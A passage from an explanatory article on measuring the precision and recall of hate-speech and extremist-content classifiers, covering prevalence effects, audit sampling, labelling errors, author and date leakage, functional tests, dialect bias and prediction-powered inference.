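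| Classifier | Held-out part of its own dataset | High-scoring tweets | 30,000 random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T, trained on US posts | 84.2 | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| HateBERT, trained on Nigerian tweets | 67.8 | 78.6 | 7.6 |
| NaijaXLM-T, trained on Nigerian tweets | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |

Some of the drop comes from rarity alone. A program that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision about equal to the share of hateful tweets, which was 50% in the high-scoring set and 0.16% in the random one. NaijaXLM-T's 33.7% is therefore about 200 times the chance level. But no setting gave it both precision and recall above 50%, so it would be a poor tool for removing posts automatically. The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so the margin of error is about 4.5 points.

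The larger Twitter study of 2026, by Tonneau and colleagues, similarly found no score threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of its eight languages, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so a moderator who read only those tweets would find hateful ones roughly 16 times as fast as by reading at random.

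A test set built from keywords also leaves out hateful tweets that contain no known hate words, such as those Rahman and colleagues found by pooling. A classifier could miss every such tweet on the platform and still have perfect recall on the test set.

### How prevalence changes precision

Let r be a classifier's recall, f its false-positive rate (the share of harmless posts that it flags) and p the prevalence. Then

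precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a classifier that catches 90% of extremist posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Prevalence | Extremist posts flagged, per 100,000 posts | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The classifier is the same in every row. At 0.1% prevalence, about eleven in twelve of its flags are wrong because there are so many more harmless posts to misclassify. To reach even 50% precision at that prevalence, it could flag at most about one harmless post in 1,100.

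A small balanced test can't show whether a classifier is that good. If the classifier flags none of the 500 harmless posts in a test, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean a precision of only 13% at 0.1% prevalence. To be reasonably confident of 50% precision, a team would need to run the classifier on about 3,300 random harmless posts, which are easy to find, and get no false positives.

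The formula also assumes that r and f stay the same on the new platform. Harmless posts from an extremist forum are harder to classify than holiday photographs, so a test based on forum posts could overstate the false-positive rate elsewhere. The most direct way to measure precision is to run the classifier on the platform and have people check a random sample of the posts it flags.

### Estimating recall from two audits

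Recall is harder to measure because it depends on posts that the classifier didn't flag. Suppose a classifier processes a million posts and flags 1,000. Annotators read all 1,000 and find that 600 are extremist. They also read a random sample of 2,000 from the 999,000 unflagged posts and find one that is extremist.

One in 2,000 is 0.05%, which suggests that the classifier missed about 500 extremist posts. The estimated recall is

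600 / (600 + 500) = 55%

This estimate rests on a single post. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated audits. With one extremist post found among 2,000, the interval for the share of extremist posts runs from about one in 79,000 to one in 360. The classifier may therefore have missed between 13 and 2,800 extremist posts, which would put its recall anywhere from 98% down to 18%.

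The next table shows how the interval narrows if annotators keep finding one extremist post in every 2,000.

| Unflagged posts read | Extremist posts found | 95% interval for recall | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 18% to 98% | 17 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 40% to 71% | 167 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 48% to 62% | 833 |

A company with the first of these audits could honestly say that 60% of flagged posts were extremist and that recall was probably at least 18%. It could not honestly claim that its classifier "catches most extremist content", even though the recall estimate is above 50%. Finding no extremist posts among the 2,000 would not show that the classifier catches everything, since the true recall could still be about 25%.

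Even a large audit can't count coded posts that the annotators fail to recognise, so the estimated recall may still be too high.

### Choosing audit posts by their scores

A team can save labour by reading more of the posts that seem suspicious, as long as it knows each post's chance of selection. A post with a one-in-50 chance then counts as 50 posts in the estimate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's classifiers. A small constant added to the score gives every item some chance of selection.

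Selecting items by both views and score, rather than by views alone, raised the share of violating items in the samples by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. In a simulation, it made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Relying much more heavily on the score widened the interval, because a violating item with a low score was then very unlikely to be selected and, when it was, counted for a huge number of others.

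Violations that a model scores low can also make a confidence interval too narrow. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, estimated the share of fraud in 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled, 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 63% to 82% of the time when a model guided the selection, compared with 92% when the selection was random. The model had given 39 of the fraudulent transactions a fraud probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that when a sample included none of these 39, the estimated share of fraud was too low and its interval too narrow.

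Unfamiliar coded posts would probably cause the same problem, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a code gives the post a low score. Suppose annotators read 1,000 random posts from the 950,000 with the lowest scores and find no extremist posts. The true rate among the 950,000 could still be 0.3%, or about 2,850 missed posts. A sensible audit would cover some high-scoring unflagged posts and a large random sample of the rest.

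### Errors in the audit itself

Wrong labels matter more when the target class is rare. If r and f are now the labeller's recall and false-positive rate, the measured prevalence is

measured = r × p + f × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. In the audit of 2,000 unflagged posts, the same false-positive rate would produce about two false positives, more than the one extremist post that the recall estimate depended on. A second expert should therefore check every positive label in an audit.

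A standard correction, called Rogan–Gladen, reverses the formula:

p = (measured − f) / (r − f)

This corrects 0.19% to 0.10%, but only if the team knows f precisely. If it believed f was 0.15%, the corrected figure would be 0.04%. Dobi and colleagues estimate both error rates on items drawn the same way as the main sample, because a convenient set of easy examples could give misleading rates.

### Separating authors, platforms and periods

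A classifier can score well by recognising who wrote a post. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete examined a widely used set of about 16,000 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. A program that only recognised those two users would have an F1 of 87%.

They repeated two published experiments on this dataset that had reported F1 scores above 90%. One had trained its word embeddings on the test tweets as well as the training tweets. The other had duplicated hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could appear in both the training and test sets. The table gives macro-F1 after correcting each error.

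| Test | Embeddings with decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Test tweets kept out of training | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Tweets from a different dataset | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The last two rows combine racist and sexist tweets into one class, which should, if anything, make the task easier. Separating the authors had a larger effect than correcting either technical mistake.

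The remedy is to put all of an author's posts in either the training set or the test set, and to limit how many each author contributes. Arango and colleagues capped users at 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. F1 for hateful tweets in a third dataset rose from about 21% to 53% for one method and 62% for the other, although the new training set was half the size. Some of this gain may have come from the wider range of subjects in the added tweets.

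Subject matter can mislead a classifier even when the training and test posts come from different authors. Many of the sexist tweets in the same dataset were about women commentating on football. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, took a classifier trained on that dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, when at most 5% were.

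Testing on a platform that supplied no training data exposes such shortcuts, including the source confound in labels borrowed from forums. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found that harmless comments in a Wikipedia dataset were skewed towards subjects specific to that site, which a classifier could mistake for general signs that a comment is harmless. Wiegand and colleagues found that classifiers transferred fairly well between datasets of mostly explicit abuse. One trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on tweets. Classifiers trained on datasets with more implicit abuse mostly scored between 50 and 70 on other datasets. Those datasets also came from narrower searches, so implicit language may not be the only cause of the lower scores, but the results are a reason to expect trouble with coded posts.

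The team should split the posts into training and test sets by date. After an attack, thousands of people may post the same slogan within a week. A random split puts some of those posts in the training set and others in the test set, so the classifier can succeed by memorising the slogan. Training on posts up to June and testing on posts from July onwards comes closer to real use. The team should also choose its score threshold on a separate set of posts, since a threshold tuned on the test set makes the classifier look better than it is.

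### Functional tests, counter-speech and dialect

A functional test consists of short examples that each check one ability. The best-known collection for hate speech is HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2021. A team could write similar examples for its own codebook:

| Test post | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "Group X is right. Join them before it's too late." | Extremist |
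| "Group X wants you to 'join before it's too late'. Don't." | Not extremist (counter-speech) |
| "Police found Group X leaflets at the station." | Not extremist (news) |
| "I spent two years in Group X and I'm ashamed of it." | Not extremist (former member) |

Such a test can reveal a specific fault in a classifier, but a pass is weak evidence of how well it will perform on a platform. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues tested two small language models, several open classifiers and Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. For English, Perspective scored 95.1% on HateCheck and 10.1% on random tweets. Rarity explains part of this gap too, but real posts are also less tidy than test sentences.

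Counter-speech needs its own false-positive rate, measured on real posts, because a low overall rate can hide frequent errors on it. Suppose 1,000 of the million posts in the earlier example quote or condemn extremist content, and the classifier flags 300 of them. If flagged posts are removed, nearly a third of this counter-speech disappears. Those 300 posts make up three-quarters of the classifier's 400 false positives, but its overall false-positive rate is only 0.04%.

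The classifier also needs to be checked on each dialect. In *NaijaHate*, the classifier trained on US posts gave very high hate scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you?" because one of its words is spelled like an American antisemitic slur. *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection* (Otey, Biester and Wilson, 2025) cites several studies that found bias against African American English. A team can test for such bias by having speakers of each dialect label a sample of ordinary posts, then comparing how often the classifier flags the harmless ones.

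Clustering can help people review a classifier's mistakes. Otey and colleagues clustered 196 errors made by an English classifier, and the clusters mostly matched the group each post targeted. In an intruder test like those used for topic models, people spotted the error from another cluster 68% of the time. On Arabic errors clustered with the same kind of embedding, people did worse than guessing.

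### Recall by subgroup

Overall recall can also hide the fact that a classifier misses posts from one movement, as in Silcock and Löwe's experiment with hate against different religions. A team should report recall separately for each ideology, language and platform, and for coded and explicit posts. Otey and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave sentences lower scores when they contained dog whistles than when slurs replaced them. A classifier that misses coded posts could still have high overall recall if most of the test posts are explicit.

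These figures are imprecise when they are based on few examples. If a classifier catches 9 of 10 jihadist posts, its recall on that group could be from 56% to almost 100%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range is 82% to 95%. A random sample will rarely contain 100 posts from a small movement, so the team has to search for them. The result then describes recall only on the kinds of post that the search could find, so the team should report it separately from the random audit.

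### Retesting as codes change

A test set from 2024 contains no codes that people coined in 2026. A classifier's score on it would stay the same even if users replaced half their vocabulary and the classifier missed most of their new posts. The team therefore needs regular random audits, perhaps every three months, along with examples of newly documented codes and of innocent uses of the same words. It should report recall on recent codes separately, because results on older codes could otherwise hide a decline.

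The old test set still helps detect changes in the system. If a language model does the labelling and its score on the old posts suddenly changes, the likely cause is an update to the model or prompt. Dobi and colleagues keep model versions fixed where possible and retest their labelling system on newly checked examples. They treat a sudden rise in measured violations as suspect until experts have examined the items behind it.

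When a test reveals a code that the classifier missed, the team will want to add the posts that use it to the training set. The team must then remove those posts from the test set and should replace them with new examples.

### When statistical corrections help

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones to estimate a quantity such as the share of extremist posts in a collection. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proved that its confidence intervals are valid whatever model supplies the predictions. For a share, the estimate is

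average prediction on all posts + average of (human label − prediction) on the labelled posts

Suppose a classifier flags 12% of 100,000 forum posts. Annotators label a random sample of 1,000 of these posts and find 150 extremist ones, while the classifier flags 110 of the same 1,000. The classifier's count is too low by 40 in 1,000, or 4 percentage points, so adding 4 points to its 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. If the classifier missed 60 extremist posts in the sample and wrongly flagged 20 others, the margin of error is about 1.7 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give an estimate of 15% with a margin of 2.2 points. Matching the corrected estimate's margin without the classifier would take about 600 more human labels.

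The correction works only if the labelled posts give a fair estimate of the classifier's average error across the whole collection. This rules out posts chosen by active learning, which include an unusual number of difficult cases, and posts used in training, on which the classifier makes fewer mistakes because it has learned their labels. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) lists both conditions: the labelled and unlabelled items must be random draws from the same population, and the model must be independent of them. Labels from Twitter in 2024 therefore can't correct an estimate for Telegram in 2026. Posts can have unequal chances of selection if they are weighted as in the audits.

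Poor predictions can make the original method less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the predictions receive, down to zero if they don't help.

Neither version helps much to measure a classifier's recall on very rare content. With a random sample of 2,000 posts from a million, each additional missed post that annotators find raises the estimated total by 500. The correction also applies only to the estimate for the whole collection, so it can't identify which posts are mislabelled.
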